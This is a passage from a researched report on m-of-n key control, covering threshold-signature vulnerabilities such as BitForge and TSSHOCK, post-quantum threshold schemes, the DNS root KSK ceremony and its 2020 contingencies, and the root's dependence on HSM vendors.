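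The BitForge vulnerabilities let a single corrupt signer extract the whole private key while taking part in signing. According to Fireblocks, they affected more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects. Makriyannis and colleagues described four attacks, which needed about a million signatures, 256, 16 and one, respectively. Two widely used protocols, GG18 and GG20, had left out a necessary zero-knowledge proof, so even programmers who followed the published design wrote vulnerable software. Programmers implementing a third protocol, Lindell17, had departed from its design and mishandled failed signatures. According to SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover ‘BitForge’ vulnerability affecting multiple crypto wallets* (2023), Coinbase, Zengo and Binance had fixed their wallets by the time of the announcement.

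Also in August 2023, the security firm Verichains published three attacks under the name TSSHOCK. It listed nine affected libraries and networks, some of which Fireblocks had probably counted too. In several of them, one dishonest signer could obtain the whole key after one or two signatures without the others noticing. False proofs could pass because programmers had shortened the proofs to save time or encoded their contents ambiguously. Most of this software had been through security audits. Auditors had reported one of the weaknesses in 2019 but rated it low in severity.

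A similar attack succeeded in May 2026 against THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, which lost about $10 million. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) puts the loss at $10.7 million. By THORChain's account, the attacker joined as an ordinary signer and supplied faulty key material that passed the software's checks. Over two and a half days, the attacker made hundreds of signing attempts fail, and each failure leaked a little of the other signers' shares. Eventually the attacker could reconstruct the entire key and sign alone. The signature looked like any other, so the network's automatic defenses did not react until the money was gone.

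The attack combined three flaws that THORChain's security team knew about but had judged minor individually. The library's maintainers had fixed all three by 2024, but THORChain was running an older copy. THORChain now plans to abandon GG20 and is considering vaults that require two signatures made with different kinds of cryptography, so that an attacker would have to break both. The attack did not expose funds held under Schnorr-type signatures.

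Newer protocols and simpler ones have had problems too. Dfns' *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched* explains that a successor to GG20 also lacked a necessary check, which could expose the full key despite the protocol's security proof. Trail of Bits (2026) reviewed NEAR One's threshold ECDSA software and found two serious flaws that could let attackers extract the key. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw in the key-generation step of several products, including some that use FROST. One participant could secretly raise the threshold, which would not expose the key but might let that participant alone stop the group from producing valid signatures.

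A flaw like BitForge effectively turns a 5-of-7 wallet into a 1-of-7 wallet for anyone skilled enough to exploit it. Multisignatures avoid this danger because the signers never compute with one another's secrets. A smart contract can contain mistakes of its own, but the code that counts signatures is far shorter and easier to inspect than a threshold ECDSA protocol. A multisignature therefore seems the safer default when the verifier can count signatures. If the verifier can check only one signature, FROST is preferable to threshold ECDSA, provided the verifier accepts Schnorr signatures.

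### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break FROST, BLS and ECDSA by solving the discrete logarithm problem, no matter how the group had divided its key. With a multisignature, the attacker would at least have to repeat the calculation for m different keys.

Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate that a future machine with 20,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would need 26 days to break one key of the kind Bitcoin uses. Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026) give separate estimates for the same kind of key in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* gives 2029 as Google's planned date for moving to quantum-resistant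 cryptography. Porechna cites a US executive order of June 2026 that requires the most important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

The leading replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024. An ML-DSA signer draws a random number, computes a candidate signature and checks whether publishing it would reveal something about the private key. If it would, the signer discards the candidate and tries again. The check depends on the private key, so a group has to run it on key shares without revealing them.

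This makes threshold signing slow or limits the size of the group. According to *TALUS* (2026), earlier schemes that produce standard ML-DSA signatures either support only a handful of signers or need many rounds of messages for each signature. The TALUS scheme does most of the work before the message arrives. At ML-DSA's middle security level, about 32% of the random values that members prepare are usable, so they need just over three for each signature. An older method hides the shares under extra random noise, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) notes that this makes a signature about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size, and ordinary ML-DSA software would not accept it.

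NIST's other new standard, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions. Hash functions are designed to have no useful algebraic structure, so adding the hashes of two shares gives nothing meaningful. Porechna cites a 2026 result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that signers would have to jointly compute the hash function on divided secrets, which she thinks would take far too much computation.

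Research teams answered NIST's call for threshold schemes with 60 planned submissions, presented in three rounds of previews in 2026. The planned schemes include FROST and threshold versions of BLS, ECDSA, ML-DSA and hash-based signatures. Teams must next submit full specifications with open-source software and test results. NIST said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round, which ended in October.

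New attacks could still change the list of candidates. In 2026 researchers used AI to find an attack on HAWK, a newer quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST has not standardized. Cryptopolitan, a cryptocurrency newsletter, reported that the attack does not affect the ECDSA and Schnorr signatures that Bitcoin uses. As of August, nobody had reported a comparable attack on ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. One team still presented a threshold version of HAWK to NIST in the autumn.

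Porechna of EternaX Labs proposes leaving the signature algorithm undivided. Each member approves an operation with an ordinary signature of any type, and the members also jointly produce a "seal". They prepare for this in advance by creating shares of two random numbers, k₁ and k₂, for each future operation. Nobody knows either number in full. A hash function turns the operation into a number x, and each approving member calculates k₁·x + k₂ with their own shares. Lagrange interpolation then produces the seal from any m of the results.

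The gate then checks both the signatures and the seal. A thief who has stolen m signing keys but no shares would usually fail the seal check. The exception is an operation that the robbed members have approved but the gate has not yet carried out, because approving it reveals their shares for it. Members can switch to ML-DSA one at a time, but a quorum that includes an older key is only as secure as that key.

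However, the result is not an ordinary signature, so Bitcoin would not accept it, and the designers of a gate would have to program the new checks. They could instead have an HSM make the checks and then sign with a master key, but anyone who broke into that HSM could bypass the quorum. So far the scheme exists as a demonstration program, which still uses signatures that a quantum computer could break.

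Designers who control the gate also have a simpler option, an ordinary multisignature with ML-DSA keys. The members never divide a key, so they avoid the difficulties of threshold signing. The main drawback is size. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) notes that ML-DSA, unlike BLS, has no built-in way to combine signatures. Five signatures at the middle security level take up about 16.5 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for one FROST signature. That would heavily burden a blockchain that handles thousands of payments a second, but it hardly matters for a gate that handles a few important approvals a day.

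## How does the key ceremony for the internet's root zone work?

The operator of the internet's root zone stores its most important signing key whole inside HSMs in two guarded buildings in the United States, and the m-of-n rule governs who can activate those machines. The operator doesn't use threshold signatures or multisignatures, which let key holders act from separate places.

### What the root key signs

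A browser finds a website by asking a resolver, a computer that looks up names in the domain name system. The resolver starts at the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for .com, .de and every other top-level domain, and works down from there. Without signatures, an attacker could give the resolver a forged answer and send the user to a fake website. Under DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the system, the operator of each zone can sign its records and vouch for the keys of the zones below. No zone above the root can vouch for its key, so resolvers store their own copy of the root's public key, known as the trust anchor.

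Different organizations operate the root zone's two keys (CircleID, 2023). Verisign, a US company, signs the zone's records with the zone signing key (ZSK). The key signing key (KSK) signs only the list of the root's current keys, which includes Verisign's. A resolver that trusts the KSK can therefore trust the ZSK, and through it every record in the root. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, is responsible for the KSK. Its affiliate PTI does the work, which is still called by its older name, IANA.

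Someone who stole the KSK could sign a false ZSK and forge answers for any domain. But the KSK signs only a few lists of keys each quarter, so PTI can keep it offline and bring people together whenever it needs a signature.

### What the officers and the staff hold

PTI keeps copies of the KSK in El Segundo, California, and in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community, and nobody may serve at both sites. Activating an HSM takes three of the seven. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires that Crypto Officers be "selected from organizationally separate parties not affiliated with PTI, ICANN, or Verisign".

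The officers do not take home any part of the KSK, or even the credentials that activate the HSM. Each takes home a metal key to a safe deposit box inside PTI's building, and the credentials stay in the box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) assigns everything else needed for signing to staff:

| Item | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Key to an officer's deposit box | The Crypto Officer |
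| Guard key, which each box also needs | The ceremony administrator (staff) |
| Combination of the safe containing the boxes | Two safe controllers (staff) |
| Combination of the safe containing the HSMs and encrypted backups | Two other safe controllers (staff) |
| Entry to the ceremony room | An administrator and an internal witness together (staff) |
| Share of the key that decrypts the backups | A Recovery Key Share Holder |

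The smart cards have a PIN, but it protects nothing, because the published policy sets it to 11223344 on every card.

The Recovery Key Share Holders are seven other outsiders, who serve both sites. Each keeps a share of the key that encrypts the KSK's backups, usually in a bank deposit box near home, and must prove once a year that they still have it. Any five of them can recover that key by combining their shares. PTI would need them only if all its HSMs failed. Five who conspired couldn't obtain the KSK without also taking a backup from one of PTI's safes. If three lost their shares, nobody could use the remaining four to decrypt the backups.

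The recovery holders therefore have actual shares of a secret, which no locksmith can replace, while the Crypto Officers have keys to drawers in someone else's building.

### An afternoon in El Segundo

PTI holds about four ceremonies a year, normally alternating between the two sites. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records the one that began at 1 p.m. on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo. The ceremony's purpose was to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two old HSMs.

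A signing ceremony needs at least nine people under the 2022 procedure: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, a system administrator and three officers. PTI tries to bring a fourth officer in case one cannot perform the role. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign as usually attending too, and members of the public can apply to watch.

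The administrator reads and performs most of the steps in a published script, while an internal witness checks each step and records any departure from the script. Neither can enter the ceremony room alone. The safes are in a cage reachable only through that room, and staff must escort the officers everywhere. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and another opens the safe that holds the deposit boxes. Each officer then unlocks their deposit box with their own key and the administrator's guard key, and takes out a sealed, tamper-evident bag of credentials.

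The HSM is connected to an offline laptop, which runs an operating system that anyone can download and compare with a published hash. Three officers' credentials, inserted one after another, activate the HSM. The administrator then loads Verisign's request from portable media. The request contains the keys Verisign plans to use and is signed with those keys to prove that Verisign has them.

Somebody could have swapped the request on its way to the room. To rule this out, participants can compare the hash on the laptop with the request's hash as a Verisign representative they know reads it aloud, in person or over a speakerphone. Alternatively, the software can check that the request follows from the previous one. Before the ceremony, staff must also confirm the hash with Verisign through a separate channel.

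The HSM then signs nine lists of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap. Staff copy the signatures to portable media for Verisign, shut down the HSM, and seal everything in new bags before anyone leaves.

In August the software ran four times, because the root was about to change its KSK. One run produced signatures for going ahead with the change, and the other three produced signatures for postponing or reversing it. According to the time stamps in the log names, the HSM's log began 72 minutes after the scheduled start, and the four runs started about an hour after that, within 16 minutes of one another. Getting the equipment out, checking it and putting it away evidently took most of the afternoon.

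PTI streamed the ceremony live and then published the annotated script, the operating system, the logs, footage from three audit cameras and a certificate of the HSMs' destruction. Departures from the script are common and usually harmless. Writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, one officer said the 57th ceremony, in 2025, was the first in his two years of service without a departure.

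All this gives the officers good evidence of what happened, but they don't personally sign the list of keys. Their credentials activate a machine that signs what the laptop sends it. They rely on the published software, the hash and each other's attention to be sure it signs the right list.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

For ten years, staff were able to solve every problem with the system on the day, but in 2020 there were two in a row that they could not.

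On 11 February, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo were replacing the locks on the safes when one safe wouldn't open. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt didn't move. In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Kim Davies (2020), then PTI's president, recalls the team wondering whether the controller had misremembered the combination or misdialed it. Davies also worried that the quorum would fly home before the safe was open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, triggering the lock's defenses.

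One of the officers described the wait in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). Three of them could stay, the minimum needed, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. The delay did no harm because the new signatures were for April to June. PTI's rules require each ceremony to be held at least 33 days before its signatures are needed, partly to allow for such delays.

The pandemic was harder to wait out. PTI had planned the next ceremony for 23 April in Culpeper. In late March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a discussion on a mailing list for people who run the domain name system (dns-operations), that he did not have high confidence of reaching the normal quorum. Some officers had withdrawn, and others could not get flights. PTI had spread the officers around the world to make collusion difficult, which also made them harder to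 assemble for legitimate work. Its planners considered leaving the root zone unsigned as a last resort.

They moved the ceremony to El Segundo instead. Four of that site's officers sent their keys to four different employees in the Los Angeles area, who stood in for them. According to ICANN, whose board approved the plan, only seven people were in the building, all of them staff. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists signatures for three quarters, enough to last until the end of March 2021. PTI held back the later signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time.

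The HSM worked as usual because it received a full set of credentials and cannot distinguish an officer from an employee holding the officer's card. The ceremony technically satisfied the 3-of-7 rule, but everyone who physically used the credentials worked for the organization that the officers were supposed to act as a check on.

### What staff may do without the officers

PTI wrote this experience into its rules. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), the steps staff may take when officers are unavailable depend on how much time is left and whether either building is open.

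- If the current signatures will last long enough, staff reschedule the ceremony.
- If they won't, officers can send in their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging, provided there is time.
- If the keys cannot arrive in time, staff film the event, prepare signed statements about it, drill open the deposit boxes and sign without the officers.
- If neither building is accessible, staff generate a temporary KSK in another HSM elsewhere and publish it as a new trust anchor.

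When staff expect a long disruption, they can also prepare extra signatures in advance, as they did in 2020. This requires approval from the executives of ICANN and PTI.

After an emergency signing in one of the buildings, PTI must hold another ceremony as soon as enough officers can attend in person, and give them new box keys. Staff must tell the officers that an emergency ceremony is coming, but the procedure doesn't require the officers' approval. Five officers who stayed away would be a blocking group under the 3-of-7 rule. They could delay a signature, but PTI could treat their absence as an emergency and drill open their boxes.

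The temporary KSK gives staff limited power because resolvers would not trust it until their operators installed it, and many would be slow to do so. A new key made without the officers can therefore publicly fail to be adopted, whereas anyone who gains access to the existing key can use it immediately.

### Are the officers a lock or witnesses?

PTI's plans for April 2020 set off an argument about what the officers were for. Sergey Myasoedov (2020), a subscriber to dns-operations, warned that opening the boxes without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. When Davies asked what worried him, he replied that staff could perform any operation with the KSK without the officers present. He saw the officers as the only source of confidence.

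Davies answered that he hoped confidence did not depend solely on the officers. Anyone could watch a ceremony, outside auditors had approved the controls every year since 2010, and PTI published the footage, software and logs. If people thought trust depended on the officers, he wrote, PTI had either explained its other controls badly or needed to do more. Erwin Lansing (2020), another subscriber, thought the problem was mostly one of perception. He too would rather avoid drilling a safe, because of the images it brings to mind, but thought it might be the most practical choice.

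Myasoedov was right about the mechanism. Four employees (an administrator, an internal witness and one controller for each of the two safes) could together reach everything in the safe room and drill open the boxes whose keys they lacked. They would then have an HSM, three sets of credentials and a PIN that anyone can look up. PTI knew that drilling worked because it had already drilled the boxes of two officers who had resigned.

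However, according to Davies's slides, the design is primarily meant to prevent undetected access, because PTI can replace a KSK that it knows somebody has misused. On this view, the box key is useful even though someone could drill through the lock. Four dishonest employees would have to get past cameras and sensors, and then hide a ruined lock and a torn bag from the officer who next opened the box. The officers are better described as witnesses, each with a lock that leaves evidence if it is broken. When IANA announced its contingency plans in March 2020, it said that the officers attend to witness the use of the key.

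The system's weakness is that it is slow. Each building normally hosts a ceremony only about every six months, so an officer who misses one might not see the box for a year. Davies raised a related concern that adding more sites would leave each one idle for longer and give intruders more opportunity. Replacing the KSK is also slow, as the latest change shows.

Hallam-Baker, whose proposal for threshold signatures appeared earlier, suggested on the list that PTI look into them so that officers could take part from separate places. He expected certified hardware to take at least five years. This design would be stricter, because if the officers kept key shares at home, staff could not get around their absence by drilling locks in California. But if five of them could not or would not take part, the root's signatures would expire, and resolvers that check them would start rejecting answers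 for much of the internet. PTI could not recover by starting over, as the cryptographers who lost a trustee's key in 2025 could by holding their election again. Letting staff bypass the officers in an emergency is therefore a reasonable choice for the root, though it would be a poor one wherever the staff are the main danger.

### Changing the key in 2026

The root zone's KSK first changed in October 2018 and changed again on 11 October 2026. This change, called a rollover, takes time because millions of separately run machines may hold a copy of the old public key. Many resolvers can learn the new key automatically. They accept a key signed by the old KSK after it has appeared in the root zone for about a month.

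According to ICANN's slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, preparations for the second rollover began in 2020, but the officers could not travel until 2022. PTI generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it when the maker of its HSMs discontinued them. It generated another in 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025. The officer writing for LACNIC cites a study by Duane Wessels of Verisign, which found that about 90% of resolvers had accepted the new key after the month's wait. PTI then allowed another twenty months before using it.

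ICANN reported on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The notice adds that ICANN had heard of some affected systems and was assessing them. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter's report from the first days, describes two cases. A mail administrator said that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find signed domains, and that email had piled up. An owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. When the newsletter queried Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers on the Monday after the change, both validated the root's list of keys, though Google was still using a stored copy signed by the old KSK. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported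 a failure on the dns-operations mailing list.

These are scattered reports rather than a measured failure rate, and some failures came late because resolvers may keep the old list of keys for up to two days. Still, the disruption seems to have been small. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can return to using it until then.

The calm also depended on more than a year of notice. If someone stole the KSK tomorrow, PTI could generate a replacement within days, but many resolvers would not yet trust it. Davies's slides raised the possibility of a standby key, which PTI would store elsewhere and resolvers would trust in advance. This would shorten the delay, but PTI would have to guard another site and key just as carefully.

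For the next rollover, ICANN (2026) proposes generating an ECDSA key in 2027 to replace the current RSA key, and retiring the old key completely by 2030. ECDSA keys are hard to divide, so the change would not make Hallam-Baker's idea easier to carry out.

### Ceremonies that create a secret to destroy it

PTI has to keep the KSK usable for years, but some cryptographic systems need a secret only once, to calculate a set of public numbers, and are safest if nobody ever knows it. For example, anyone who knew the secret behind the original public numbers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, could have created counterfeit coins without being noticed. Ethereum relies on a similar secret for KZG commitments, short summaries that let computers check pieces of a large body of data. Anyone who knew that secret could prove false statements about the data.

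In Ethereum's ceremony, participants took turns. Suppose Ann picks 3 as the secret, using the small numbers from earlier, where g is 8 and the modulus is 103. She publishes the remainders of 8³ and 8⁹, which are 100 and 76, and deletes the 3. Ben picks 5. He raises Ann's first number to the power of 5 and her second to the power of 5², which gives remainders of 66 and 79, and deletes the 5. These are the remainders of 8 raised to 15 and to 15², so the secret is now 15, but neither of them has seen it. Each later participant multiplies the secret by another random number and proves that they built on the previous result.

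An attacker needs every participant's number to learn the final secret, so one person who picks a good random number and deletes it protects everyone, even if all the others conspire. Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants and used a different procedure with the same property. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 collected more than 140,000 contributions. The main remaining danger is a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in software that all the participants use.

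Misusing the secret would therefore take all n participants. The same n-of-n rule for the KSK would create a constant risk of being locked out. A setup ceremony avoids that risk because nobody needs the secret again, whereas PTI has to find three particular people every time it wants a signature. It doesn't matter if a setup participant later dies or disappears, so organizers can keep adding strangers, each of whom makes the result safer.

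## How much do key ceremonies depend on hardware and software vendors?

The people at a root key ceremony can check one another and the software on the laptop, but they can't see what happens inside the HSM, so they have to trust the company that made it. ICANN learned how much depended on one such company when it had to change suppliers.

### What an HSM does with a quorum

An HSM is a small computer that can generate and use private keys, and it normally never releases them in readable form. Its firmware, the software built into the device, controls all of this, including the m-of-n rule. The device already holds the whole KSK before three Crypto Officers insert their credentials, and the firmware checks those credentials before allowing signing. Faulty or malicious firmware could therefore allow signing with two credentials, or none. It could also make an extra signature while a genuine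 quorum was in the room, and the officers would have no way to notice.

A manufacturer can reduce this danger by encrypting the stored key under a secret that takes m credentials to rebuild. Malicious firmware couldn't use the key until a real quorum presented its credentials, but it could copy the key then. Threshold signatures avoid this problem because no single device ever holds enough of the key to sign.

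### The end of the Keyper

PTI had designed its ceremonies around an HSM called the Keyper, then the only suitable device with the highest US government certification. On 13 April 2023, PTI announced in IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* that the manufacturer would stop making it and leave the business without a successor product.

The Keyper had no function for moving a key to another company's device. This is a sensible precaution, since a thief could misuse such a function. But it meant PTI could change suppliers only by rolling the KSK over again.

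PTI had announced a month earlier that it would generate its next KSK that April, for use from about 2025 to 2029. It went ahead on 27 April because having no new key would have limited its options later. It also bought spare Keypers and explored reconditioning old ones with new batteries. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* explained a few months later that PTI had left the new key out of its published trust anchors because it would probably generate another on different hardware. PTI never used the 2023 key, which would have outlived the support for its HSMs, as Wessels and Arends (2026) note in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

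ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* describes the search for a device to replace the Keyper. PTI owned enough Keypers to continue for many years, but it didn't want to rely on them after the manufacturer's support ended. Models from Thales and Utimaco reached the final tests. PTI chose the Thales Luna, mainly because it has a built-in screen, which makes its operation easier to follow, and backs up keys to a dedicated HSM.

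PTI generated the current KSK on a Luna on 26 April 2024, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The key began signing three and a half years after the announcement about the Keyper.

### What ICANN accepted in exchange

On the Keyper, one key controlled who could activate the device and another encrypted its backups. The Luna uses a single key for both purposes, which makes the credentials in El Segundo identical to those in Culpeper. ICANN considered this acceptable because each officer's metal key still opens a deposit box at only one site. The separation between the sites now depends on the boxes and safes, because credentials stolen in Culpeper should also activate an HSM in El Segundo.

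Restoring a Luna HSM requires several types of credential, so ICANN planned to give all seven recovery holders full sets instead of only a share of the backup key. More of the material that can activate an HSM is now outside PTI's buildings.

The Luna also lets its operators clone sets of credentials. One passage in ICANN's plan allows copies at any time, while another allows them only when the original set is created. If cloning is possible only at the start, the witnesses at that ceremony could have counted every copy that will ever exist. If it is possible later, the 3-of-7 rule also depends on nobody cloning a set during a later ceremony or a break-in. The plan gives no separate reason for accepting the feature.

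The largest concession was accepting a lower certification level. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels. Roughly, Level 2 requires a case that shows signs of tampering, Level 3 requires the device to detect and respond to some attempts to open it, and Level 4 is meant for places with no physical protection of their own. PTI's rules had required Level 4 under the older FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4962* lists the Luna at Level 3 under the newer FIPS 140-3.

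ICANN gave two reasons for accepting the lower level. In its view, the main difference is that a Level 4 device constantly monitors its case and erases its keys if someone breaks in, even when switched off. This requires constant power, and ICANN warned that relying on a long-life battery can create a single point of failure. That is a reasonable worry for a machine that spends most of the year in a safe. ICANN also argued that if intruders reached the HSMs, it would respond in the same way whichever level the devices met, so it saw no need for extra precautions.

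The second reason addresses the response but not the harm that thieves could do before the KSK is replaced, which is a slow process. If a stolen HSM had erased its key, the thieves would have no key to use during that time, but a well-equipped laboratory might eventually extract the key from a Level 3 device. ICANN's own comparison of the levels also lists protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it malfunction, only at Level 4.

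The Luna's FIPS 140-3 certificate was not ready when PTI generated the key. ICANN called this a low risk given Thales's reputation, and assumed the certificate would arrive before the key entered operational use. NIST issued it on 7 February 2025, twenty months before the key first signed. But PTI had already published the key in the root zone on 11 January, and IANA's policy treats publication as the start of a key's operational period.

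The policy allowed this because it now accepts a device that is still under review. PTI had published new rules for the Luna six weeks before generating the key (Foley, 2024, *Root KSK Operations Documentation Updates*). The certificate is interim and expires on 6 February 2027 unless NIST extends it, but the KSK may remain in use for years after that.

Verisign had also relied on the Keyper. Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, announced that Verisign would start signing the root zone with a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025. Verisign planned to keep the previous quarter's ZSK published for 80 days instead of the usual 10 so that it could go back to the old device. The root's two keys are therefore again in devices from the same company. Wessels did not name the model, so the devices may run different firmware. Still, a common-cause failure, such as a break-in at Thales or another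 withdrawal from the market, could affect both keys at once.

### Flaws that certification missed

Independent researchers rarely examine HSMs, which are expensive and usually locked away. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes an exception. The security team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, found 14 vulnerabilities in one HSM model from a major vendor. The team assumed that an attacker controlled the computer attached to the HSM but had no credentials for the HSM itself.

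From that position the team could extract every secret key remotely. It altered the login check so that the device accepted an administrator without valid credentials. A quorum of smart cards depends on the same kind of check. The team also found a way to install unofficial firmware, and built a backdoor that survived later updates and made the device's random numbers predictable. Ledger did not name the vendor, but said it worked closely with the team and fixed the flaws in a firmware update.

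The HSM was certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. In their conference slides, the researchers, Bedrune and Campana, observed that HSM certification mostly concerns attacks on hardware and asked what it covers in software. An attack like theirs would be harder at a root ceremony, where the laptop is offline and runs published software. But malicious firmware could also come from the factory or in an official update.

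In 2024 the security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's secure elements, chips that protect keys inside products such as passports, login tokens and hardware wallets. Signing with ECDSA requires dividing by a secret nonce, and the time Infineon's software took to do this depended on the nonce. NinjaLab's Thomas Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a widely used login token. After measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, he could work out the private key.

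The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. An attacker would need physical access to the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. NinjaLab thought people were still safer using the tokens than without them.

An m-of-n rule helps against EUCLEAK even if every member has the same model of token, because the attacker must get hold of m tokens. It helps much less against a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely on many devices at once. If a vendor's devices generate predictable random numbers, an attacker could calculate all the members' keys without touching any device.

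The Luna's certificate lists "non-invasive security", the category that covers measurements like Roche's, as not applicable. According to ICANN's comparison of the standards, this category is optional for devices with more than one chip. PTI therefore depends more on its safes than on the certificate to protect the KSK from such an attack.

Certification can also delay repairs. When NinjaLab published its findings, Infineon had a patch, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The Luna's certificate covers firmware version 7.7.3, whereas ICANN's plan a year earlier gave 7.7.2 as the current version. An owner who must use certified firmware may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected one still awaiting approval.

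### Spreading keys across vendors

The benefit of using several vendors depends on how the group stores its keys across them. Copying one key into two makes of HSM protects the group if one vendor closes, but it also lets an attacker steal the key through a flaw in either make.

The root zone has been in a similar position since early 2025. Resolvers have come to trust both the 2017 key, which PTI keeps in Keypers, and the 2024 key, which it keeps in Lunas. They accept a valid signature from either. This gives PTI a fallback if the Lunas fail, but until it revokes the 2017 key, a thief who extracted either key could forge the root's records.

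A multisignature is safer because an attacker has to break m different keys. Each holder can use an ordinary HSM of a different make, and the gate counts the signatures. To keep any one vendor's devices from forming a quorum or blocking one, the holders must use no more than the smaller of m − 1 and n − m devices from each vendor.

| Rule | Most devices from one vendor | Vendors needed |
|---|---|---|
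| 2-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 2 | 4 |

Both the 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 rules require at least four vendors, so that no vendor supplies three of the seven devices. A flaw in three identical devices would give an attacker a quorum under the 3-of-7 rule, and the failure of all three would lock the group out under the 5-of-7 rule.

Finding four vendors may be difficult, since only two models reached PTI's final tests. A group with less demanding requirements could include cheaper tokens, but different brands may contain the same parts. NinjaLab found Infineon's flawed software in an older Feitian token as well as in Yubico's YubiKeys. Feitian and Yubico now sell products with their own cryptographic software, and as far as NinjaLab knows, EUCLEAK does not affect them. A group that wants real diversity should therefore ask who made each device's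 chip and cryptographic software, as well as who assembled it.

The root cannot use this design because resolvers accept one valid signature and don't check for more. Threshold signatures would solve that problem if off-the-shelf HSMs could help produce them. The HSM that Ledger studied let customers install their own programs, so a group could in principle add threshold signing to some devices. But if every member installed the same program, one mistake in it could compromise them all.

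Even with several vendors, the gate that counts the signatures remains a single point of trust. It is easier to inspect than an HSM because it holds no signing keys, so its operator can publish the code. The operator can also run several independently written versions on different hardware and require them to agree before the action goes ahead.

### Checking the software and the signatures

PTI publishes an operating system image for each ceremony, as in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026). The image is reproducible, so anyone who builds it from the published materials in the prescribed way should get an identical file. Outsiders can therefore check that PTI has not secretly added anything.

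However, the ceremony software uses a library from the HSM's vendor to communicate with the device, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025). The vendor supplies this library precompiled, so rebuilding the image shows only that everyone has the same copy of it. Rebuilding also doesn't verify the firmware inside the HSM. Reproducible software reduces the need to trust PTI, but the HSM's vendor remains a single point of trust.

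Anyone can check the published signatures on an ordinary computer with software independent of Thales. This would catch a wrong list of keys or an invalid signature, but not an extra signature that the HSM had made and kept hidden. The HSM's log is weak evidence that no such signature exists, because the firmware that makes the signatures also writes the log.

A valid signature can also leak the key. The current KSK uses a form of RSA in which each list has only one valid signature, so malicious firmware cannot hide information in it. ICANN has proposed moving to ECDSA, in which every signature depends on a secret nonce. If malicious firmware chose nonces that the firmware's author could predict, the author could calculate the private key from one published signature, even though that signature would pass every public check.

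Outside checks are weakest when the HSM generates the key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) includes the script and log for the present KSK, but a public key made from predictable random numbers looks like any other. Many HSMs have a standard function for mixing in outside randomness, so witnesses could in principle contribute dice rolls, but the backdoor that Bedrune and Campana built also took over this function.

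Distributed key generation on devices from several manufacturers would be a better remedy, because the sum of the members' numbers is unpredictable if even one number is random and secret. But it is much harder for RSA keys, and ordinary HSMs don't support it.

PTI will probably have to keep trusting one vendor at a time, but it can make leaving that vendor easier. IANA now plans to change the KSK about every three years and to publish each new key about two years before using it, so that PTI can switch early if necessary. PTI could generate the next key on another company's HSM, which would give it a replacement if Thales discontinued the Luna or researchers found a serious flaw in it. During those two years, though, a flaw in either company's device could expose a key that resolvers trust.

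## What does a valid quorum signature prove about human consent?

A valid quorum signature does not show whether the key holders read the proposal, agreed with it and could have refused, even when every HSM works as its maker promises. A gate that receives the signature needs other evidence to establish these things.

### What the mathematics guarantees

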